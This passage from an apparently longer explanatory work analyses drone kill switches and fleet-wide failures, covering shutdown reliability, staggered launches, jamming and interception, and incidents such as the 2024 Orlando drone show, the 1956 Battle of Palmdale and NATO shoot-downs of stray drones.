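A switch that cuts the power after, say, 5 seconds without an authenticated heartbeat would close that gap, because a drone that flew out of range or destroyed the tower would bring itself down. In the scoring example, the drone would then lose most of its points by escaping the operator. A civilian operator can accept this design if the link is good and the ground below is clear.

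On an armed drone, designers could put the relay in the weapon's firing circuit instead, so that losing the heartbeat disarms the warhead and leaves the drone flying. An enemy with a jammer could then disarm the weapon but not bring down the drone. This design is safer for people on the ground than one that drops an armed drone on them, but a commander who expects jamming may still reject it.

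## Stopping many drones at once

A software fault in one drone is usually present in every other drone of the same type. If something triggers the fault in all of them at once, the command centre has to stop a whole fleet in the time it would normally have for one drone.

### Identical drones, identical faults

Scharre argues that armies should therefore add up the damage that all weapons of one type operating at once could do. His worst case is "mass fratricide", in which large numbers of autonomous weapons attack their own side because of a hack, an enemy's trick or a software error. Soldiers also attack the wrong targets, but two people in the same situation often judge it differently. Scharre considers it extremely unlikely that thousands of soldiers would make exactly the same mistake.

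Copies of a program do not vary in this way. Scharre describes an experiment with image-recognition software. Given patterns that look to people like static or wavy lines, the software labeled them as animals or objects with more than 99.6% confidence. Every copy of that software would make the same error, so an enemy who found one misleading pattern could use it against a whole fleet.

He also warns that a low error rate can sound safer than it is. A weapon that attacks friendly forces in one encounter out of 10,000 would do so about 100 times in a campaign with a million encounters. If those errors are spread over weeks, commanders can withdraw the weapon after the first few, but not if one event triggers the fault in every weapon at once. The eight F-22s whose computers failed at the date line were flying together. If they had crossed an hour apart, the first pilot could have warned the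 other seven.

### Fewer drones failing together

Staggered launches use that kind of warning. Suppose a fault appears 5 minutes into each flight. If an operator launches 1,000 drones together, all 1,000 fail, but if the operator launches 10 a minute and stops launching a minute after the first failure, only 60 have taken off. Staggering does nothing against a false satellite signal, an intruder's command or a fault triggered by the clock, because these can affect every drone in the air at once.

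It also works better for short flights. Scharre compares the HARM, a missile that homes in on a radar and flies for about four and a half minutes, with the Harpy, a loitering munition that can search for radars for more than two and a half hours. An army launching one a minute would have four or five HARMs in the air when it discovered a mistake, but about 150 Harpys. It could stop launching either weapon, but might be unable to recall the Harpys already flying.

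An operator could also run different software on each half of the fleet. If each program has a 1% chance of a mass failure each year, a fleet running one program has a 1% chance of all 1,000 drones failing. With two independent programs, the chance that 500 fail is about 2%, and the chance that all 1,000 fail is 0.01%. The average number of failures is the same, but losing the whole fleet is much less likely.

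Real programs fail less independently than that. In an experiment published in 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of one program through a million tests, and the versions failed together far more often than expected by chance. Programmers tend to make mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem.

Limited ammunition caps the damage even if nobody intervenes. A Harpy destroys itself when it attacks, so 1,000 of them can hit at most 1,000 wrong targets, while 1,000 reusable drones with four missiles each could hit 4,000. This cap doesn't help with unarmed drones, which hurt people by falling on them or flying into them.

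### Drones that miss the broadcast

One radio message can reach any number of drones, so an operator can try to stop the whole fleet with a single broadcast. The Iridium prototype's link worked 96.6% of the time. If each of 1,000 drones has a 96.6% chance of receiving a command, about 34 will miss it. At the 99.9% availability that the test ranges wanted, about one will miss it. Even then, the chance that every drone receives the first broadcast is only 37% (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰).

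Repeating the command, like adding a second link, helps much less if the misses share a cause. The last column of the table assumes that half of the 34 drones have dead receivers from the same faulty batch.

| Broadcasts sent | Drones still flying at 0.966, independent misses | Drones still flying at 0.999, independent misses | Drones still flying at 0.966, half the misses permanent |
|---|---|---|---|
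| 1 | 34 | 1 | 34 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.001 | 17.3 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.000001 | 17.0 |

If the misses come from outages of the whole network, all 1,000 drones miss the command in 3.4% of emergencies and none miss it in the rest. The average is still 34 drones per emergency, but repeating the command every second does not help until the outage ends. The Iridium test measured one receiver over time, so it cannot show which of these patterns a fleet would have.

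A drone can also receive the command and fail to stop. If each switch fails once in 1,000 uses, about one drone in a fleet of 1,000 will keep flying. Repeating the broadcast won't stop it if the failure is a stuck relay.

Confirmations take longer as the fleet grows, because the drones reply over a shared radio channel. At the old Iridium speed, a 30-byte reply takes a tenth of a second, so 1,000 drones replying in turn would need 100 seconds. The operator should keep repeating the stop command without waiting for every reply.

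### The same delay with more drones

A delay that is tolerable for one drone can be intolerable for a fleet:

expected injuries = number of drones × injuries per drone per minute × minutes of delay

Suppose a rogue drone injures one person for every 500 minutes it flies, or 0.002 people a minute. The table shows the expected harm from a 5-minute delay for different numbers of drones, and how short the delay would have to be to keep that harm at the level one drone would cause in 5 minutes.

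| Rogue drones | Expected injuries after 5 minutes | Delay that keeps expected injuries at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 5 minutes |
| 10 | 0.1 | 30 seconds |
| 100 | 1 | 3 seconds |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.3 seconds |

No person can notice a fault and react in 0.3 seconds. An operator with 1,000 drones therefore has to accept more harm, fly them where they can hurt fewer people, or rely on automatic stops.

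In this example, the delay before the broadcast matters more than the drones that miss it. If 34 drones fly on for another 20 minutes, they add about 1.4 injuries to the 10 that the fleet has already caused.

Cutting the motors of the other 966 drones is dangerous too. If one falling drone in 500 hits somebody, the shutdown injures about two people, as many as another minute of rogue flight would. Waiting 10 seconds for a second person to approve the shutdown would add an average of a third of an injury in a real emergency, but it could prevent a mistaken shutdown that injures two people.

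The delay may grow with the size of the fleet, because a shared fault can set off hundreds of alarms at once. In Scharre's account of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators in a control room with some 2,000 alarms took 2 hours 20 minutes to discover that a valve was stuck open.

### The Orlando drone show

A drone seriously injured a seven-year-old boy at a holiday show in Orlando on 21 December 2024. The problems began with the set-up. The operator, Sky Elements, planned to fly 500 drones, each weighing about a kilogram, from a small peninsula in Lake Eola.

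According to the *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US aviation accidents, about five drones did not accept their launch data. The crew got all 500 onto the network about five minutes before the show and restarted the fleet. Two drones still showed problems, so the crew removed them. Every system on the others showed green, and the countdown began.

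But the crew had not sent the file with the final flight paths. The layers of drones rose unevenly, and some drones collided as they moved to their first formation. Many fell, and one sped towards the audience. The operator and police recovered about 43 of the affected drones, and another five probably fell into the lake, which together make up nearly a tenth of the fleet.

According to *NTSB* (2026), a report by the local station WDBO, NTSB investigators later concluded that the probable cause was the pilot's failure to centre the show over the launch site. The centre was about 5 metres off, which gave drones the wrong flight paths, and the heading was off by about 7 degrees. The misalignment brought the show about 18 metres closer to the spectators. A stray drone flying at 10 metres a second covers that distance in 1.8 seconds, which is longer than the reaction time in EASA's planning method.

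The wrong heading also brought the geofence too close to the audience, so one mistake compromised both the flight plan and the safeguard against leaving it. The fence's buffer was wrong too, because Sky Elements had cut it from 5 metres to 1 metre twelve days earlier and the pilot had not updated the laptop. The company had no formal process for a second person to check any of these settings. A drone that followed its instructions would still have flown in the wrong place, and its instruments would have shown no fault.

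After the collisions, the pilot watched the remaining drones and let the show continue. He judged this safer than pausing it, given the steps involved, the drones' flight paths and the need to recover the ones in the air. The remaining drones finished the show and landed without further incident. His choice is understandable, since cutting every motor would have dropped about 450 more drones. But continuing wasn't necessarily safe, because they were still flying too close to the crowd. A show operator needs a way to bring the whole group down without collisions, and has to practise it before an emergency.

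The FAA suspended a remote pilot's licence for multiple safety violations at the show. Sky Elements told investigators that it now allows more time for setup, gives pilots more training and requires a chief pilot or second-in-command to check the preparations before launch. These measures address the cause of the accident better than a faster kill switch would, because a second person could have noticed that the centre was wrong while all the drones were still on the ground.

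### Stopping one drone or the whole group

A fault in just one drone in a group calls for a different response. On 29 March 2025, one drone in a show of 540 over Durham in northern England climbed to 196 metres and left its geofence, according to the AAIB. Its motors cut out automatically. The operator, the manufacturer and the software's developers agreed that vibration, possibly from a worn motor, had led to wrong position and altitude estimates.

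Because the stop was automatic, the operator didn't have to find one stray drone among 540 lights. However, the drone landed in a hedge 50 metres beyond the area the operator had kept clear, which already extended 60 metres from the show on every side. Without air resistance, a fall from 196 metres takes 6.3 seconds, and a drone drifting sideways at 10 metres a second would travel 63 metres in that time, so the boundary needed to stop the drone at a lower height.

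Published switches for groups have handled far fewer drones than a drone show uses. The Army Research Laboratory's system covers up to eight. *Wireless event-based kill-switch for safe and autonomous UAS operation* (Uddin, Ahad and Kafi, 2023) describes one that can terminate sixteen flying drones at a time and reactivate them together or individually. This switch checks that a command is authorised and can work manually or automatically. The automatic mode removes the human delay, but if all sixteen units use the same rule, an error in it could bring down sixteen healthy drones.

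### Could a drone army cause a global catastrophe?

In *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?*, Alexey Turchin starts with a simple estimate of what it would cost to kill everyone with drones. He assumes one self-destructing drone for each of 10 billion people, at a 2018 price of $30 per drone, so the drones alone would cost $300 billion. He thinks a superpower would pay at most $100 billion, so the price per drone would have to fall to $10 or less.

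Turchin sets other conditions too. The drones would also need a range of more than 1,000 km, perhaps with the help of larger carriers, and the ability to get through defences. Superintelligent AI would have to arrive several years after cheap drones that can find people by themselves. Somebody would have to build a huge drone army, and a war, a cyberattack or a mistaken command would have to turn it on civilians. He puts the chance of extinction by this route at about 1%, though he does not calculate it from the separate conditions. He thinks it much more likely that drones would add to a catastrophe that also involved nuclear or biological weapons.

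His list of defences includes lasers, nets, jamming and bunkers, but not a central kill switch controlled by the army's owner. He mentions only that built-in limits, such as switching off after ten hours or staying inside a set area, would make autonomous drones safer. A ten-hour limit would come too late to prevent an attack, but it would stop lost drones from threatening people for years, as landmines do.

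A working switch would matter most after a mistaken command, because the owner would want to stop the attack. After a cyberattack, it would help only if the intruder had not also taken control of the switch. In a deliberate attack, the owner would not want to use it. Jamming, one of Turchin's defences, could make an accidental attack worse, because people trying to protect themselves might block the owner's stop command.

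The switch would also have to be extremely reliable. If a stop command reached 99.9% of a billion drones, a million would keep flying. If each drone killed one person, as Turchin assumes, that could mean a million deaths.

In *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023) set the threshold for a global catastrophe at a million deaths across several regions of the world within a few years. They conclude that autonomous weapons are unlikely to reach it by themselves in the near term, partly because of cost. They cite an estimate by Anthony Aguirre that an attack causing 100,000 casualties would cost $40 million, assuming $100 drones, a 50% success rate and a doubling of the cost for delivery. A US Minuteman III nuclear missile costs about $48.5 million with its three warheads, so a state that already has nuclear weapons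 would save little by using drones instead.

Production is the other main barrier. Maas and colleagues cite a 2019 forecast that the world would buy only about 2,000 attack drones in the following decade. Ukraine's government has since reported making more than two million drones of all kinds in 2024. This weakens the case that production is a barrier, though most drones in that war have short ranges and need crews. Maas and colleagues also note that states could expand production quickly, costs could fall, and one drone could carry enough weapons to kill many people.

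They also omit a central kill switch from their discussion of autonomous weapons, although they mention that terrorists might take over existing fleets by cyberattack. Such an intruder would not have to buy the drones, so their cost would offer little protection. The danger would depend on how many drones the intruder could launch and whether the owner could still stop them. Armies can limit that number without a radio link by storing drones with their batteries removed, so that no command, mistaken or malicious, can launch a drone until a crew has installed its battery by hand.

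## Jamming, shooting down or waiting when the switch fails

If a drone's kill switch fails, people can still get out of its way, jam its signals, send another aircraft to shoot it down, or wait until its fuel or battery runs out. Most of these take minutes. Jamming and shooting can also endanger people the drone would never have reached.

### Clearing people and aircraft out of the way

Moving people away doesn't affect the drone, so an operator can order it on weak evidence. The time it takes depends mostly on the exits. At Goodwood, about 200 guests left a roof terrace while the drone climbed, and they had about six minutes. If a stairway lets two people through each second, 200 people can leave in 100 seconds. Only 40 could leave that way in the 20 seconds before the survey drone reaches its spectators, even if they started at once. Hurrying a crowd down a staircase can also injure people.

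Governments can warn whole regions. On 20 May 2026, a Ukrainian drone flying towards Vilnius led Lithuania to issue its first air alert to the general population, and residents and leaders went to shelters, according to AFP's *French NATO jets shoot down stray drone in Latvia* (2026). On 1 September, Estonian forces detected about a dozen drones near the border at around 2 a.m. One flew towards the city of Narva but turned back, and half an hour later another crossed into the south-east of the country. Myronyshena reported in *Estonia, Romania report drone incursions amid Russian and Ukrainian aerial attacks* (2026) that NATO jets took off but held their fire, and that the alert ended at about 5:30 with no damage. Three and a half hours of disruption is tolerable once, but people may stop taking cover if it happens every week.

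Air traffic controllers can keep aircraft away from a drone they can see on radar by clearing a corridor ahead of it. If they lose sight of it, the area they have to clear grows quickly:

area = π × (speed × time since the last sighting)²

The large long-endurance drone from the earlier table flies at 50 metres a second, so ten minutes after the last sighting it could be anywhere in a circle of about 2,800 square kilometres. After an hour the circle covers more than 100,000 square kilometres, about the size of Iceland.

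### Why jamming seldom helps

A jammer drowns out radio signals with noise. Schweizer (2021), in *Cloud-based Command and Control for Security and Drone Defence Applications*, explains that jamming forces a drone to start its contingency measures, which usually makes it abandon its mission. Jamming therefore depends on the drone's own response to a lost link. If that response has already failed, as in a fly-away, jamming the same link has no further effect.

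| Why the drone ignores its operator | Jamming the command link | Jamming satellite navigation |
|---|---|---|
| It lost its link and does not follow its stored procedures | No effect, and the operator cannot reconnect | It may drift, land or change course |
| An intruder is steering it by radio | Cuts off the intruder, and the drone then flies home, lands or hovers | The intruder may still steer it by camera |
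| An intruder is sending it false positions | No direct effect | Can drown out the false signals too |
| Its software chose the wrong goal | No effect if it needs no commands | It may miss, and hit something else |

Jamming is most useful when an intruder is steering the drone by radio and the drone's lost-link response still works. Even then, the drone does not react until its lost-link timer runs out.

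Jamming the link also blocks the owner, who may be close to regaining control. Some drones change frequency when they meet interference. Schweizer notes that a jammer therefore usually has to cover the whole band, which can disrupt other radio users. Public authorities generally reserve jamming for themselves, so a company that loses control of a drone near a crowd would have to wait for someone with the equipment and legal power to jam it.

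Jamming satellite navigation can affect a drone that does not respond to its control link, because many autopilots depend on those faint satellite signals, but the effect is hard to predict. A multirotor that can no longer hold its position may descend where it is or drift with the wind. In a wind of 5 metres a second, it would drift 900 metres in three minutes. A winged drone has to keep moving, and may hold its heading or estimate its position with a growing error. Drones built to resist jamming may not be affected.

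A drone that loses track of its position may also be unable to find its way home or detect that it has crossed a geofence. Under the European draft standard, an automatic termination system that has lost its position must eventually switch itself off. Jamming satellite navigation to stop a rogue drone could therefore disable the last device able to stop it.

Interference can divert a drone without ending the danger, as the stray drones over the Baltic states show. Latvia's army attributed one drone's arrival in June 2026 to Russian electronic warfare, according to *French jet on NATO mission shoots down drone in Latvian airspace* (Sytas and Laizans, 2026). The interference may have protected targets in Russia, but the drone flew on over Latvia.

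### How long an interception takes

An interceptor chasing a drone that is flying straight away from it needs:

time to intercept = time to launch + gap at launch ÷ (interceptor's speed − drone's speed)

Suppose the large drone goes rogue 50 km from an air base, and a fighter that flies at 250 metres a second needs 10 minutes to take off. By then the drone is 80 km away. The fighter closes the gap at 200 metres a second and reaches the drone 16 minutes 40 seconds after it went rogue. A fighter already in the air 50 km away would reach it in 4 minutes 10 seconds. The drone would reach the town in the earlier example after 10 minutes, so only the fighter already in the air could catch it in time.

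Reaching the drone is only part of the job. Somebody has to identify it and authorise the shot, and the pilot has to choose a place where the wreckage can fall. If the large drone breaks up at 3,000 metres, pieces that keep its forward speed fall for about 25 seconds and land 1.2 km ahead, ignoring air resistance. The danger then depends on how many people are there:

people in danger = people outdoors per square kilometre × area hit in square kilometres

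If the wreckage of a drone covers 1,000 square metres, shooting it down would endanger three people on average over a town with 3,000 people outdoors per square kilometre, but only 0.03 over farmland with 30 per square kilometre. Waiting for farmland makes the shot a hundred times safer in this example, but the drone may turn back towards the town while the pilot waits.

Schweizer describes interceptor drones that catch small drones in a net and carry them to a safe place. Pellets, lasers or electromagnetic pulses are also possible, but they put bystanders in more danger. An interceptor waiting beside the crowd might just be quick enough to stop the survey drone. If the operator takes 6 seconds to notice and 4 to decide, and the interceptor launches in 3 seconds and flies out at 25 metres a second, it meets the drone 66 metres from the crowd. The drone would then be about four seconds away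 from the crowd, leaving no realistic chance of a second attempt.

A team that relies on its own sensors also has to find the drone first. Schweizer's example of a small detection system picks up radio signals from drones up to 2 km away, a distance the survey drone would cover in a little over two minutes. If the drone transmits nothing, the team needs radar, cameras or microphones, and Schweizer advises treating its path as unpredictable.

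### The Battle of Palmdale

On 16 August 1956 the US Navy launched a radio-controlled target drone, a converted Hellcat fighter, from Point Mugu on the Californian coast. It took off at 11:34, did not respond to commands, and turned towards Los Angeles instead of flying out over the Pacific. The Navy called for fighters within minutes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘Battle of Palmdale’*.

The interception went wrong even though two F-89 jets were available at a base five miles away and the drone was slow, unarmed and painted bright red. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Flightdeck Friday*, which quotes the aviation historian Peter Merlin at length, the crews caught up with the drone at 30,000 feet (9,100 metres) and followed it back over Los Angeles, waiting for it to reach emptier land. When they tried to fire, the drone kept circling, and a design fault in the automatic firing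 system blocked the rockets whenever the jets were turning.

The drone then headed for Los Angeles again, so the crews switched to firing by hand. The Air Force had removed the jets' gun sights, considering them unnecessary with automatic aiming. Each jet fired 42 unguided rockets, then 32, then 30, and all 208 missed.

The rockets started three large fires that burned about 600 acres (2.4 square kilometres). One fire came within 100 yards of an explosives plant. Another rocket exploded in front of a moving car and put 17 holes in its radiator, bonnet and windscreen. Fragments tore into two houses. Nobody was hurt by the rockets or by the drone, which eventually ran out of fuel and crashed in an open field eight miles east of Palmdale's airport.

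Merlin defends the decision to shoot on the grounds that the Navy could not know the drone would miss every home and business in Los Angeles. That justifies sending the jets, but it is a weaker defence of firing unguided rockets near Palmdale, because rockets that missed the drone could also hit homes and businesses. Guided missiles reduce this danger, but they can still miss, and a successful shot still drops wreckage.

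### Two air forces fire on their own drones

On 13 September 2009 a US Air Force crew lost control of an MQ-9 Reaper, a large armed drone, during a combat mission in Afghanistan. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Reaper crashes in Afghanistan*, the drone was on course to leave the country, so a crewed aircraft acted to bring it down in a remote northern area. It hit a mountainside at about 5:30 a.m., and the Air Force had no reports of civilian injuries or damage. A spokesman quoted in Smithsonian magazine's *Robot airplane goes AWOL, gets shot down* said the order to fire came only after the Air Force had tried every option for regaining control.

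Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-15E Helped Bring Down Errant MQ-9* summarises a fuller account that came out nearly a year later through leaked military documents. An F-15E fighter from Bagram Airfield fired a Sidewinder missile that destroyed the Reaper's engine. The drone's crew, who had regained control at the last minute, then steered it into the mountain. If this account is right, the crew chose where the drone fell, and jamming the link to stop it could have prevented them from doing so.

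A Russian case from 5 October 2024 looks similar, but the loss of control is an inference. An S-70, a stealth drone weighing more than 20 tonnes, fell near the Ukrainian city of Kostiantynivka, about 20 km from the front, after another aircraft shot it down. BBC's *Mystery of Russia's secret weapon downed in Ukraine* reported that the attacker was apparently a Russian Su-57 fighter and that neither government had commented officially. Analysts believed Russia had most likely lost control, possibly because of Ukrainian jamming. Britain's defence ministry also called this likely, according to Euromaidan Press' *UK intel*. RAND's *Putin's Drone Strategy Shows the Cracks in Russia's War Machine* (2024) states the loss of control as fact.

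Unnamed defence officials told Russian news channels that the drone had malfunctioned on a test flight and the accompanying fighter had shot it down for safety. Jennings pointed out in *Ukraine conflict* that the wreckage contained munitions, which suggests a combat mission. The BBC's explanation, that Russia wanted to keep the drone out of enemy hands, fits the location better than the safety explanation. The same day, ABC News' *Ukraine downs a Russian warplane and Russia claims gains in the east* described photographs of an aircraft's charred remains after it landed on a house near Kostiantynivka and the house caught fire. At the time, Ukrainian officials still thought it was a piloted Russian plane.

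The Russian pilot had an advantage over the Americans because the fighter and the drone reportedly took off together, from a base about 600 km from the front, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s S-70 Okhotnik crash casts doubt on Russian claims*. An escort already flying alongside a drone needs almost no time to reach it, but few owners could afford one for every drone.

### Strays over Turkey and NATO's eastern border

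On 15 December 2025 Turkish F-16s shot down a drone that had approached from the Black Sea. The defence ministry said the drone was out of control, but it didn't know whose drone it was, so it must have judged this by observing the drone from outside. *Turkish defense ministry describes tricky shoot-down of wayward drone* (Yaylali, 2025) reports that the drone was small and reflected little radar energy, and that its height and speed were hard to measure. The military combined radar, cameras, electronic sensors and early-warning systems to confirm its track, and also had to allow for civilian air traffic.

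The ministry said the pilots shot the drone down at the most suitable place but did not disclose where or when. Residents of Elmadağ, 30 km east of Ankara, reported an explosion in the air that evening. If that was the shoot-down, the drone had already crossed much of the country. It broke into very small pieces over a wide area, so investigators had more difficulty finding out where it came from.

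In 2026 such interceptions became frequent along NATO's eastern border. A Romanian jet shot down a Ukrainian drone over Estonia on 19 May. On 8 June a French Rafale shot down another drone near the Latvian village of Berzgale, about 30 km from the Russian border. NATO command made the final decision to fire. Authorities had told residents to shelter indoors, and nobody was hurt.

The early warning seems to have mattered a great deal. The French jets took off from Šiauliai in Lithuania, roughly 270 km from Berzgale. At 250 metres a second, that flight takes 18 minutes, while a drone at 50 metres a second would need only 10 minutes to fly 30 km in from the border. Unless the jets flew much faster or the drone took a longer route, the jets must have taken off before the drone reached Latvia.

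On 24 July a Romanian F-16 on an air policing mission fired a missile at a drone over unpopulated land near Padina, north-east of Bucharest (The News International, *Romanian F-16 fighter jet shoots down drone over its airspace*, 2026). Romania's defence minister said the pilot had a fraction of a second to engage it (Ionescu, *Ministrul Apărării spune că „militarii români fac minuni”*, 2026). A jet cannot safely fly as slowly as many drones, so the pilot may get only a brief chance to fire on each pass.

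Three weeks later, on 16 August, a Spanish F-18 shot down a drone that had entered Romania from Moldova. The debris fell in an unpopulated area, according to CBS News' *NATO fighter jet shoots down drone in Romania near border with Ukraine*. El Imparcial's *Dos F-18 españoles de la OTAN derriban un dron* reported that two Spanish jets were already on patrol.

On 15 September an Italian jet downed a drone near the Lithuanian city of Kaunas. The defence minister said that the drone carried an explosive and that only an examination of the debris could show whether it was Russian (Sytas and Laizans, 2026, *Italian NATO jet downs drone in Lithuania*). Pilots in such cases have to act before anyone knows whether the drone is lost or attacking.

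### Waiting for the fuel to run out

Waiting needs no equipment and adds no danger, but the drone comes down wherever it happens to be. A winged drone with plenty of fuel, like the one that escaped in Latvia, could travel thousands of kilometres first.

A drone can also keep flying after its engine stops. On 31 August 2025, a damaged wire shut down the fuel system of a Reaper on a mission in the Middle East. Its crew in South Dakota glided it for nearly 10 minutes before a forced landing, according to *US destroyed a lost Reaper drone after hard landing in Middle East* (White, 2026). That crew still had control and could choose where to land, but a rogue drone might glide just as far with nobody steering it.

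Waiting makes most sense when the drone is over the sea or empty land and is likely to stay there. Waiting is riskier if the drone carries a live warhead. CBS News reported that in August 2026 a drone exploded close to an international gas pipeline soon after crossing from Romania into Bulgaria.

### What gave the interceptors time

| Case | What stood ready | How long the drone flew uncontrolled | Outcome |
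|---|---|---|---|
| California, 1956 | Two jets at a base five miles away | Until its fuel ran out | All 208 rockets missed and started fires |
| Afghanistan, 2009 | A fighter at Bagram | No duration released | The engine was hit, and the crew crashed the drone into a mountain |
| Ukraine, 2024 | A fighter reportedly flying alongside | Unknown, and loss of control is inferred | Wreckage fell about 20 km from the front |
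| Turkey, 2025 | F-16s that had to take off | No duration released | Debris scattered over a wide area |
| Latvia, June 2026 | NATO jets based in Lithuania | About 10 minutes over Latvia, if it flew straight in at 50 m/s | No injuries or damage |
| Romania, August 2026 | Two fighters already on patrol | No duration released | Debris fell on unpopulated land |

Nobody can calculate exact interception times for these cases without the missing durations, but the interceptors all had enough time and space to attack. The Reaper was over remote mountains, and even the 1956 drone, which passed over a major city, flew high enough and long enough for two jets to make three attacks. Fly-aways that ended without an interception, such as that of the Army's Shadow in 2017, also lasted for hours.

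There isn't that much time when a small drone flies beside a crowd. The quadcopter in the earlier example reaches people in 3 seconds, before a guard could aim a net or a spectator could cross the street. In such places, distance, a physical barrier or a roof must already be protecting people when the fault occurs.

### The cases nobody hears about

These incidents are a poor guide to how often kill switches fail. A large drone that flies for hours, crosses a border or draws missile fire makes the news, but a drone whose operator cuts the motors over a field after 10 seconds may go unreported.

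Suppose 1,000 drones go rogue and kill switches stop 950 of them. If the public hears about 10 of those successes and 40 of the 50 failures, the switch appears to fail in 80% of known cases, although it failed in only 5% of all cases. The true failure rate could equally be higher than the known cases suggest, because some failures may go unreported too, such as when a small drone hits a tree.

Drone Wars' *Drone Crash Database* draws on press reports, social media and official investigations, so it is likely to miss incidents that end without attracting attention. It includes a Ukrainian Bayraktar TB2 shot down over Kyiv on 4 May 2023 after its crew lost control. The Aviation Safety Network records a Reaper that the US Air Force deliberately crashed into an Afghan mountain in June 2021. The 2025 Reaper crash became public only a year later, when the Air Force released its investigation into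 the loss of the $23 million aircraft. A cheap delivery drone that lands safely after an emergency stop is unlikely to get that much attention.

The known cases also make the time available look longer than it usually is. A drone has to stay in the air for several minutes before anyone can send a jet after it, so a list of interceptions leaves out every accident that ended within seconds. To learn how well kill switches work, regulators would need operators to report every emergency use, including the successful ones, with the times of the fault, the command and the landing.
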